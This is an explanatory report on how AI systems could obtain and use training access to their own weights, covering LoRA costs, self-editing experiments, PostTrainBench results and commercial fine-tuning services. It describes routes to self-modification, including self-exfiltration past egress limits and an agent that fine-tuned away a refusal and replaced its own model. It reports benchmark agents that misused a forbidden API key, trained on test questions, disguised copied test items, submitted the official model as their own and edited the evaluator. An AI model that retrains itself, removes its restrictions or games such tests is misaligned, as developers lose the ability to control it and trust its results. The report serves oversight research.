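# How an AI system could gain training access to its own weights

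## What training access is and what it requires

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns input text into output text. Its weights are the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Institute for Security and Technology). Developers set the weights by training. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. A checkpoint is a saved file holding one version of the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data or rewards. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a usable assistant or agent.

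Training access is the ability to change a copy of a model's weights, directly or through an interface. Engineers at an AI developer routinely have it. A deployed model normally does not, because it only receives and produces text, and that text cannot change its stored weights. This separation has weakened now that companies run models as agents that write and execute code, hold passwords and work for hours on a computer. Such an agent can start a training job much as a person would, and that job can train a copy of the agent's own weights.

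### What a conversation changes

A developer deploys a model by loading a checkpoint onto servers. The copy that answers requests is called the served copy, and it reads its weights without changing them. A conversation changes only the context, the text in front of the model, which every later word depends on. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026) describes the usual arrangement as one in which a developer trains a model once and freezes it, and a user can then change only the prompt, which is gone when the task changes.

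An AI product can seem to learn without any change to its model's weights. When an assistant remembers a user's name the following week, it usually hasn't been trained since; the software around it saved a note and put the note back into the context. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as two coupled parts, a trained model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can rewrite much of its scaffold and behave quite differently while its weights stay the same. Deleting the notes brings back the old behaviour. A change to the weights would remain after that, and undoing it requires restoring an earlier checkpoint or training the model further.

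### Reading, writing, training and replacing

"Access to the weights" covers four powers that often come apart.

Reading the weights means being able to inspect the numbers but not change them. In practice, a system that can read the weights can also copy them and run the model elsewhere. Reading can reveal a surprising amount about a model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from a second model's weights that the second model had been trained to play the video game Pong.

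Writing means putting new values into the file. A training program does this, and so does weight editing, in which a person or model changes the values directly without a training run.

A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights without being able to see or download them. The customer uploads data, the provider trains a model on it using its own hardware, and the customer can then send requests to the result. This kind of access fits badly on the usual scale from closed to open. Brammer's version of the scale has seven levels. Its most permissive level of hosted access still has controls that stop outsiders from fine-tuning, and people can modify the model only at the levels where they can download it.

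The fourth power is replacing the served copy, which means choosing the checkpoint that answers the next request. This takes a release process at a large developer, but in a small application it may only take editing one line in a configuration file.

Without this last power, a model that changes a copy of itself leaves the running system unchanged. A server keeps using the weights it has loaded into memory until something loads a new version, even if the checkpoint file changes in the meantime. In an experiment, Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights a copy of those weights to read, overwrite and test. The weights producing the model's decisions during the session never changed, and its edits affected only the test runs it requested. An edited version came into use only when the model submitted it, and even then the next session began from the original weights. The Rio Times'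 *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that gains therefore do not accumulate across sessions. The newspaper also found no independent replication of the result, though this does not affect the description of the set-up.

*Self-WSP* (2026) has the opposite arrangement. Its instructions to a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, include the line "Adopted weights generate your next decision." After each adopted edit, the edited model chooses the next one, so improvements and damage both carry forward.

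### What a self-update needs

To train its own weights, an AI system needs a copy of them or an interface that will train one. It also needs computing power and something to learn from. This can be data, meaning examples of the wanted behaviour, or a reward signal, which gives each answer a score that training increases. Finally, the system needs a test to tell whether the new version is better than the old one, and a way to run the new version, because the new weights have no effect until a machine loads them.

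Having all of these does not mean an AI system can use them well. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training without human help is more than a coding problem, because the agent has to plan several rounds, build suitable data, keep training jobs from crashing, evaluate checkpoints and track the experiment over many hours.

Training can require few resources when the task is narrow. Fan and colleagues' sessions used the weights, 3,000 practice math problems with known answers, at most 20 batches of test runs, and, for the sessions behind the largest gains, one graphics processor (GPU) for a few hours. These sessions used weight editing, which skips the part of training that takes the most computation. Testing seems to be the easiest requirement to neglect. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, with the same tools, submitted an edit that reduced its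 accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. Mathematics also makes self-training easier because a program can check the answers. An agent training itself to judge legal arguments, for example, would have to find a trustworthy grader or grade itself, and if it graded itself, training could just as easily reinforce its mistakes.

### Memory, and how adapters reduce it

Qwen3.6-27B, for example, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. Alibaba Cloud describes it as dense, meaning that all 27 billion weights are used to produce each piece of text. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file is 54 GB, which fits in the memory of one 80 GB data-centre GPU.

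Training takes far more memory than running the model, because the program keeps several other numbers for every weight. One is the gradient, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), needs two more, a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square. The program also keeps a second copy of the weights at 32 bits, because many updates are so small that they would be lost to rounding at 16 bits. *ZeRO* (2019) puts the total at 16 bytes per weight, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same accounting.

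| Held in memory during training | Bytes per weight | For 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 54 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 54 GB |
| Weights, 32-bit copy | 4 | 108 GB |
| Adam, average gradient | 4 | 108 GB |
| Adam, variance of the gradient | 4 | 108 GB |
| Total | 16 | 432 GB |

The total leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the network produces for each example. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) counts these separately, along with temporary buffers and memory lost to fragmentation. Activations grow with the length and number of examples in a batch, and can take up enough memory to prevent a job from running. *ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion weights take up only 3 GB but which could not be trained on a 32 GB GPU with the standard software of the time. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 432 GB would fill five 80 GB processors and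 part of a sixth, so anyone who can rent a single eight-processor server would have enough memory for it. This requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes.

Much of this expense is avoidable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones, now known as a LoRA adapter. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may change all d × k of its entries. LoRA restricts the change to a product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. For an input x the layer now computes

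W₀x + BAx.

B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training then adjusts only A and B, which together hold dr + rk = r(d + k) numbers. Qwen lists a hidden dimension (the length of the vector passed from layer to layer) of 5,120 for its 27-billion-parameter model. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 16 × 10,240 = 163,840 numbers, about 0.6% of the matrix's 26,214,400.

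Frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state, which accounts for most of the memory saved. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. If an adapter added 0.6% throughout the 27-billion-parameter model, it would have about 170 million parameters, which take 2.7 GB at 16 bytes each. With the 54 GB of frozen weights, the total would be about 57 GB before activations, compared with 432 GB for full training. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights, usually to four bits each, which would reduce the 54 GB to about 13.5 GB. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* is one developer's account of fine-tuning this 27-billion-parameter model.

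Adapters also make the fourth power easier to exercise. Hu and colleagues saved a GPT-3 adapter as a 35 MB file, compared with 350 GB for the full checkpoint, and they point out that a server can swap adapters while keeping the large model in memory. On such a server, replacing one small file may be enough to change the model that answers the next request. An operator can also add BA to W₀ permanently, which produces an ordinary checkpoint with the same size and speed as the original. But an adapter is useless without the weights it modifies, so it doesn't help a system that has neither a copy of those weights nor a service that will run them.

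### Assigned, taken or sought

An AI system can get training access for quite different reasons. The simplest is that someone grants it. Fan and colleagues gave their model its weights and asked it to improve them, and *Self-WSP* likewise instructs the model to improve its own weights for mathematics.

An AI system can also use training access to complete an ordinary task. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes two examples from tests by the AI security lab Irregular. In the first, a coding agent running on an open-weight Qwen model had to maintain an application that translated plain English into an invented query language. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers, asked it to fix this, and gave it full access to the command line, without mentioning training. The agent fine-tuned a model and deployed it in the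 application. Because the agent ran on the same model as the application, it replaced its own model too. In the second test, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The agent wrote a program that generated training records containing the forbidden names, and training on those records removed the refusal. Irregular ran both tests in a closed environment, and TechRadar does not report how often the behaviour occurred, so the tests show that it can happen but provide little evidence of how common it is.

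The remaining possibility is that the system seeks access because changing the weights would serve an aim of its own, though neither its instructions nor its task calls for it. An example would be a model that tried to train back a tendency its developer had removed. Irregular's agent is not an example, although a log of its second test could easily be mistaken for one if read without the instruction. The two cases differ in whether the agent would have sought access even if it didn't help with the task, and a list of commands is seldom enough to tell. The difference matters a great deal for deciding what to do with the agent afterwards. It matters less for prevention, because withholding the necessary permission stops the agent in either case.

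A system could use training access to learn skills that last. A skill in the weights takes up no room in the context and carries over to every conversation that the changed copy has. A system could also use the access to remove its restrictions. Post-training puts a model's refusals into its weights, so further changes can take them out. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes people already doing this to open-weight models, a practice called "abliteration".

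However, a system that steers toward some long-run outcome has a reason not to retrain itself. The retrained copy may steer toward a different outcome, so putting it in charge would work against the system's present aim. Training does have side effects of roughly this kind. The LessWrong post *what happens when a model thinks it is agi* recounts how Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim that they were conscious, then measured shifts in other preferences the models stated, such as sadness about being shut down. An accuracy test would not detect such a shift. It is doubtful how much this would restrain a system, since the argument applies only to systems with fairly stable aims and weakens if the system can keep the original and try out the copy first. Irregular's agent replaced the model it was running on to fix wrong answers in a query tool.

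### The four channels

A system that nobody has assigned training access could still reach a copy of itself through four channels. The first is commercial fine-tuning services, which sell training to anyone with an account and a means of payment, though the changed copy then serves only that customer. The second is open-weight models, which anyone with sufficient hardware can read, modify and train without going through a provider, but this gives self-access only to a system whose own weights are public. The third is research permissions during internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. An agent that runs training jobs there may be able to reach its own checkpoints, the served copy, or a successor model, which is a later model that the developer trains, possibly with the agent's help. The fourth is self-exfiltration, in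 which a model copies its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control. The model would have to get the whole file past any egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, and would then still need hardware to run and train the copy.

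## How well current models can change weights once they have access

How useful training access is to an AI system depends on how well the system can use it. Most of the evidence comes from agents that trained other, much smaller models. In a few experiments, models changed copies of their own weights, but those models were far weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

### Training a small model in ten hours

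*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do post-training on their own. Each agent received a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, a benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring method) to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It got no starter code, training data or recommended settings. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The benchmarks covered school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means turning a request in plain English into a correctly formatted command for another program. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. A language model checked every run for cheating, and runs that failed the check were given the base model's score.

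The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untouched base models scored 7.5%, and the versions tuned by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base models' score to 18.1% without any training. That gain is about two-thirds of what the best agent achieved in ten hours.

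Much of the agents' improvement came from getting the small models to answer in the right format. PostTrainBench weights each test in proportion to

1 / (official score − base score),

so a test on which official tuning gained little counts for more. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has one of the largest weights. Opus 4.6 raised the average there from 8.5% to 25.5%, but random guessing would give 25%. By this formula GPQA supplies about a quarter of Opus 4.6's total gain, and function calling, which went from 1.5% to 75.9%, supplies over a third. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, describes the final figure as a reflection of broad post-training competence. The range of tasks is certainly broad, but more than half of the best agent's gain came from two of them. Rank and colleagues themselves expect agents to get to around 30% fairly easily, because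 a base model often knows the answer and puts it in the wrong form.

Agents did sometimes beat the official versions on a single task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own tuned version scores 67%. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official model. These comparisons favour the agents, since Google was building a general assistant and the agent had only one score to raise. The 89% also calls for some caution, because the public "train" portion of the function-calling dataset contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it repeatedly, with three of the four base models. The cheating check should have reset those scores, so the 89% presumably comes from a clean run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss violations.

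### What a small training run costs

In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at programming. It searched the web for training data, wrote a script to train a LoRA adapter, and added a filter that removed examples resembling the test. Its first training job, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the second job succeeded. It then traced a crash in the evaluation to a missing configuration file and, with 48 minutes left, started a last run on up to 30,000 examples. Gemma's test score rose from zero to 37.3%.

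The run took 104 turns and nine hours and twenty minutes. Official post-training, by comparison, takes thousands of GPU hours. The calls to Claude cost $4.62, and renting the GPU adds between $23 and $28 at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume. The total of roughly $30 would be easy to overlook in the cloud bill of a company that trains models.

The agents mostly used well-known methods. They all used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and always after supervised fine-tuning. Agents tended to settle on a method early and then rewrite the same script with different data and settings, in one case up to a tenth version. This ordinary engineering work was enough to change a small model's behaviour a great deal.

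### Shortcuts and broken rules

Rank and colleagues had to give the agents a key for OpenAI's paid API because some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model to grade answers. The instructions forbade any other use. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this restriction after about two and a half hours and switched to public datasets. Several training attempts then produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, the agent used the key to have an OpenAI model write training examples. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. If so, the agent didn't knowingly break the rule, but the written instruction still failed to keep it from using the key for training.

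Other violations were harder to explain as lapses. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and changed the function names, which made the copying less obvious. After a series of failed training runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official tuned model as its own work. In an early version of the benchmark, which had simpler instructions, a Codex agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its score.

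An audit of the newer agents produced 23 flags for training on test material, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second, with 21.6%, and had no flags.

An agent that trained a copy of itself on the test would have a problem even if it had permission, because the test could no longer measure whether the copy had improved. The agent could then replace itself with a worse version that had excellent scores.

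### Rising scores in late 2026

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% on PostTrainBench. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex software, and 39.02% for its own system, which uses GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 on its own, in Claude Code, scored 31.70%, so about seven points came from the way the system organises the work. The system first collects candidate methods from a library of over 300 research papers. One agent then proposes a change, another carries it out and a third compares the results. They change only one part of the training pipeline at a time, so any change in the score probably comes from that part.

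A model can be trained to get better at training other models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 practice tasks and recorded frontier models working on them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, on 324 good sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.08% to 29.95%, slightly above the 27.80% that GPT-5.5 got in the same set-up. Having useful datasets downloaded in advance made this set-up somewhat easier than the official one, but it also used a less powerful GPU.

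| What produced the score | Source | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untouched | Rank and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Base models, examples in the prompt | Rank and colleagues | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Rank and colleagues | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | *TrainExplorer* | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, adapted set-up | Gao and colleagues | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer system | *TrainExplorer* | 39.0% |
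| Official tuned versions | Rank and colleagues | 51.1% |

None of these agents trained itself. Even the 35-billion-weight agent spent its ten hours training models with at most 4 billion weights. The scores show that agents can run a training job from start to finish and get a useful result, but not what happens when the model being trained is as large and as well tuned as the agent.

### A model that writes its own training data

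Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, came closer to self-training. In their system, SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A program then fine-tunes the model on its own statements, using a LoRA adapter. In symbols, if θ stands for the current weights and SE for the "self-edit" (the data the model wrote), the new weights are

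θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning. The program tests the updated model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again.

A slower outer loop teaches the model to write better training data. The model writes several self-edits for the same passage, and the program applies each one to a separate copy of the model and compares the results. It then trains the model to produce more data like the self-edit that helped most. After this training, self-written data raised accuracy on the questions from 33.5% to 47.0% and worked better than data written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

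Another SEAL experiment used abstract visual puzzles and a small model, with a billion weights. Here the model also chose training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. After practice, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. But Zweiger and colleagues tested it on only eight puzzles, and had picked ones they knew this kind of training could solve.

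SEAL's model decides what it will learn from, but the researchers set up nearly everything else. They wrote both loops, chose the passages, and supplied questions with known answers, which the slower loop needs to assign rewards. An agent with a command line could perhaps write such loops itself, but it would also need a trustworthy grader.

### A model that edits its own weights

The self-rewriting experiment by Fan and colleagues removed the training program. The model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, had to set every new weight value with code it wrote itself, and the software blocked gradients and optimizers. At the start of each session, the model received a diagnosis of its failures on 256 math problems. In one session, 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and were counted as wrong. Of the answers it finished, 96% were correct.

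Besides its weights and the test runs, the model had up to 200 runs of Python code and could read its own hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. One tool it had was a small formula for weakening a pattern in those states. If W is a weight matrix and u is a direction in the hidden states, the formula replaces W with

W − α u uᵀ W,

which reduces what the matrix writes along u by the fraction α. In that session the model compared the hidden states of answers that finished with those of answers that didn't, and tried weakening the difference in the late layers. Its tests showed that this did harm. It moved to layer 8, removed 5% of the direction there, and got a small improvement.

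A model's answers vary from run to run, so a few lucky ones can make a useless edit look good. Fan and colleagues dealt with this through a paired test. The edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that start off the random choices. For problem i, with n answers from each model, the difference is

dᵢ = (correct answers with the edit − correct answers without it) / n.

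The test reports the average of these differences over all the problems and a standard error, which indicates how far chance alone might have moved the average.

As a further safeguard in the main series of eight sessions, the software tested each finished edit on 256 problems that the model had not been able to see, and the model then chose whether to submit the edit. Fan and colleagues evaluated the submitted edits on another 490 problems, with eight answers to each.

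| Session | What the model did | Accuracy on the 490 problems (57.2% before editing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted a change to 7 layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Submitted a change to the last layer | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept no edit after its own tests | no change |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew its edit after the hidden check | no change |
| 8 | Submitted a small change to 48 layers | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are large enough to distinguish from chance, but the gain in session 1 is not. The 95% interval for session 8 runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points. That gain came from a surprisingly simple edit, in which the model added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. According to the model, this makes those layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

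These edits helped the model finish its answers but apparently did not improve its mathematics. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% before session 8's edit to 26.1% after it, while the ratio of correct answers to finished answers barely changed, from 86.1% to 86.3%. A higher token limit might have produced some of the same gains without changing the weights, but it would have used more computation. The edit is still an improvement because it permanently makes the model better at stopping when it is done, with no extra computation per answer. But it fixes only one habit, which the diagnosis had already identified.

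Fan and colleagues plot the results in order and write that the model in use only gets better, but that order was partly luck. Each session started from the original weights, so session 8's edit replaced session 2's instead of building on it. The hidden check also compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit then in use. If session 8 had come first, session 2 would have lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%.

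### Where the smaller models failed

Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights got the same task and tools. Nine in ten of the 2-billion model's code snippets failed, and it made no edit. The 4-billion model compared the original and edited versions 17 times. Each time, the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none, but the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights. It undid them all at the end. The 9-billion model's edit reduced its accuracy to zero, but the model had tested only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have revealed any loss.

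The larger model's experiments were more notable than its edits. It measured something before changing it and dropped the change when a test went badly. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. They may well be right, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, while the largest had about a dozen, most of which ended without a submitted edit. A few more attempts by the 9-billion-parameter model would make the comparison fairer.

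In a separate task, Fan and colleagues gave each model a broken copy of itself, in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong noise. The copy could not solve anything. The 27-billion-parameter model found the damaged matrix by noticing a weight 1,397 times larger than the typical one, and capped the extreme values. This raised accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged copy. The model had also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and without those changes accuracy would have been 55.0%. The smaller models did not repair any of the damage. Finding one enormous outlier is much easier than finding the weights that make a healthy model behave as it does, because those weights seldom stand out so clearly.

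### Frontier models as weight editors

The strongest models have so far edited other networks rather than themselves. Takehi and his collaborators at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had recognised a Pong-playing network from its weights. They also gave Astra a small language model that tended to repeat itself without ever reaching an answer. According to Fan and colleagues, Astra traced the loops to a single direction in the hidden states and removed it from two layers, without any training. The 27-billion-parameter model fixed nearly the same fault in itself, using nearly the same method.

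Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days at the Alan Turing Institute checking the MIT results for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They did not rerun the language-model edit, but they relay other people's criticism that the small model's math score improved because it stopped looping, and that the gain shrinks sharply when the model picks its words with different randomness settings. Astra also had Python and test runs for this task, so it did not find the fault just by reading a file of numbers.

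Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Astra writes a network from nothing. In a single reply, with no tools, Astra produced all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. The MIT group's version had scored 517, and the new ones scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not reproducing a memorised network. Two models then translated one of these networks back into Python. The Python code produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that the researchers tried.

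Astra succeeds when it can work out a rule, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and write that rule as weights. Most tasks people use neural networks for have no such rule. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that reads handwritten digits, Astra's attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with an average picture of each digit gets 82.0%, and ordinary training gets 96.7%.

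Current models' limited ability to interpret weights matters more for self-modification. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but could not run any code. When examples of this behavior were included throughout training, Astra identified the altered model in all 10 attempts. When they were added in a later round of fine-tuning, it succeeded in 7 out of 10, which it could easily have done by guessing. It never found the keyword or worked out what the altered model would do. A model searching its own weights for something its developer had added by fine-tuning would face the harder version of this problem, in a network thousands of times larger.

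Refusals may be an exception. Fan and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusal in language models to a single direction. Removing a direction takes one line of arithmetic, and finding it takes only two sets of prompts, one the model refuses and one it answers, and a way to read the hidden states.

### What a frontier model could do to itself

A frontier model with access to its own checkpoint would have no reason to edit the weights by hand, because it could use ordinary fine-tuning software, which the PostTrainBench agents already handle fairly well. Fan and colleagues ruled out gradients in their experiment to see what a model could do without them. Goworek and colleagues also point out that paying a frontier model to write weights could cost more than training them, which weakens the case for weight editing as a route to repeated self-improvement.

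A frontier model with this kind of access probably couldn't make itself much more capable in general, at least for now. The easiest gains on PostTrainBench come from teaching base models to format answers, which a frontier model has already learned in its developer's post-training. The best system still falls 12 points short of official tuning on models with 4 billion weights or fewer. An agent that can't match an expert team on a small model seems unlikely to improve on such a team's work on a very large one. This could change quickly. Scores rose from 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5 to 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in less than a year, although Rank and colleagues expect the remaining gains to require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model. *TrainExplorer*'s comparison also leaves out GPT-6 Astra.

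Narrow changes are much more feasible. Agents have already beaten official models at function calling, and SEAL's model learned new facts from text it wrote itself. Changing a tendency, such as how readily a model refuses a request, mainly takes examples of the desired behaviour, which a frontier model can write in any quantity. Irregular's agent removed a refusal this way. Such a change can matter even if it doesn't make the model more capable, and it requires much less skill than the best agents have shown.

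Such a change could still go wrong in ways the agent would not notice. PostTrainBench scores each trained model only on the task the agent was working on, so a model that became better at function calling and worse at everything else would look like a success. Rank and colleagues say that ten hours of training on one task makes a model less general. A developer runs a wide range of evaluations before releasing a new version. An agent that updated itself while doing another job would have to think of doing the same, and most agents in PostTrainBench stopped well before their ten hours were up.

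## Commercial fine-tuning services

The agents in PostTrainBench had a GPU to themselves and wrote their own training scripts. A customer of a fine-tuning service doesn't need a GPU or training scripts because the provider does the training, so this is probably the easiest of the four channels to use. But an agent can use it to change itself only if a provider offers fine-tuning for the model the agent runs on, and for many of the best-known agents, it is unclear whether any provider does.

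### A job from start to finish

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but it is still a good illustration because OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets out every request. The customer first needs an account, a means of payment and an API key, which is a password that lets a program send requests billed to the account. The customer then prepares a training file in which each line holds one example, made up of a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI accepts files with as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer uploads the file, receives an identifier for it, and starts the job with a second request that names the file, the model to train and the training method.

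OpenAI runs the rest of the job on its own machines. In the sample record it publishes, the job lasted about 15 minutes, went through the file ten times and processed 1,700 tokens. The finished record contains the new model's name, which begins with "ft:" and includes the name of the original. To use the changed copy, the customer puts this name in its requests in place of the original name.

OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning for cases where it is easier to score an answer than to write a perfect one. The customer supplied a grader instead of example answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*, OpenAI tracked the average reward during training, and customers could test individual checkpoints or resume training from them.

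An agent with a command line and a suitable key could do all of this. A current model can write 50 examples in a few minutes, and the requests are no harder than those agents routinely send. The difficult steps are getting access and switching to the new model. The agent needs an account that the provider will accept, which in practice means the account of the organization using it or a key it has found. After training, it also has to get the new model's name into the settings of the software that runs it, or it will keep running on the old copy.

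Fine-tuning through OpenAI produces a private copy of the model that the customer cannot download, so the copy lasts only as long as OpenAI keeps running it. But changes can build up over successive jobs, because OpenAI accepts a previously fine-tuned model as the starting point for a new one.

### Old models for tuning, new models for agents

OpenAI's documentation lists three models for supervised fine-tuning: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, all released in April 2025. Reinforcement fine-tuning was available for o4-mini. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules the tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, leaving GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

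OpenAI's agents run on much newer models than the ones this service can train. By November 2026, OpenAI was telling users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for its coding agent, to move to GPT-6 Sol. An agent running on GPT-6 Sol can't use the service to train its own model, though it can train GPT-4.1, which is from an earlier generation. Only an agent that still runs on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini could use the service on itself.

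Training a related model is still useful for some purposes. OpenAI recommends distillation, in which a customer collects good answers from a large model and trains a smaller one to imitate them. An agent could do this with its own answers and get a model that is cheaper to run and handles one task nearly as well. Some of the agent's habits might carry over too. But the smaller model would be weaker outside that task, and the agent's own weights would not change.

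Google Cloud describes the output of a tuning job as a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original ones. Its customers faced a similar gap in the spring of 2026. In a post on Google's developer forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer wrote that they were running a production service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down on June 17, and the customer could not find any Gemini 3.x model open to tuning. Google later mentioned a preview for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller model, but customers were still asking how to join it. It is uncertain whether Google had opened any of its strongest models to tuning by late 2026.

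Even less is public about Anthropic's models. In May, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reported that business customers could still tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, but it did not name the Claude models. The published evidence does not settle whether Amazon offers a current model for tuning or only older ones. If it offers only older ones, a Claude agent is in the same position as an agent on GPT-6 Sol. If it offers a current one, a company that runs its agents on that model could have an agent capable of ordering its own retraining.

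A lag of this kind probably arises because providers have to adapt their training software to each new model and have little reason to hurry if customers can get what they want from a better prompt. It is probably not a deliberate safeguard, so a provider could remove it at any time by adding its newest model to the list.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing the service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it extended this to organisations that hadn't sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting training jobs from the remaining customers.

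OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A model fine-tuned in the first days of that month would be usable for little more than a week, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

OpenAI's explanation is commercial. In the email to developers that Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." It did not mention safety. Some customers doubted the explanation, and one guessed in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that OpenAI was short of GPUs, which would also be a commercial reason.

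Whatever the motive, the closure reduces training access, because since May an agent that opened a new OpenAI account would not have been able to train anything there. But if OpenAI closed the service because demand had fallen, it may reopen it when demand returns, and it has said nothing about the closure that commits it to preventing agents from training its models.

The closure also doesn't apply to Microsoft, which trains OpenAI's models through its own service, Foundry, on a separate timetable. Microsoft planned to keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and to run the tuned versions until March 31, 2027. For GPT-4.1, it will accept training jobs until it retires the base model and will run the tuned versions for another year after that. An agent running on GPT-4.1 could therefore lose access to training at OpenAI and still have it at Microsoft. In May 2026, Microsoft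 also offered training for several Llama, Phi and Mistral models.

### Tinker and the open-weight models

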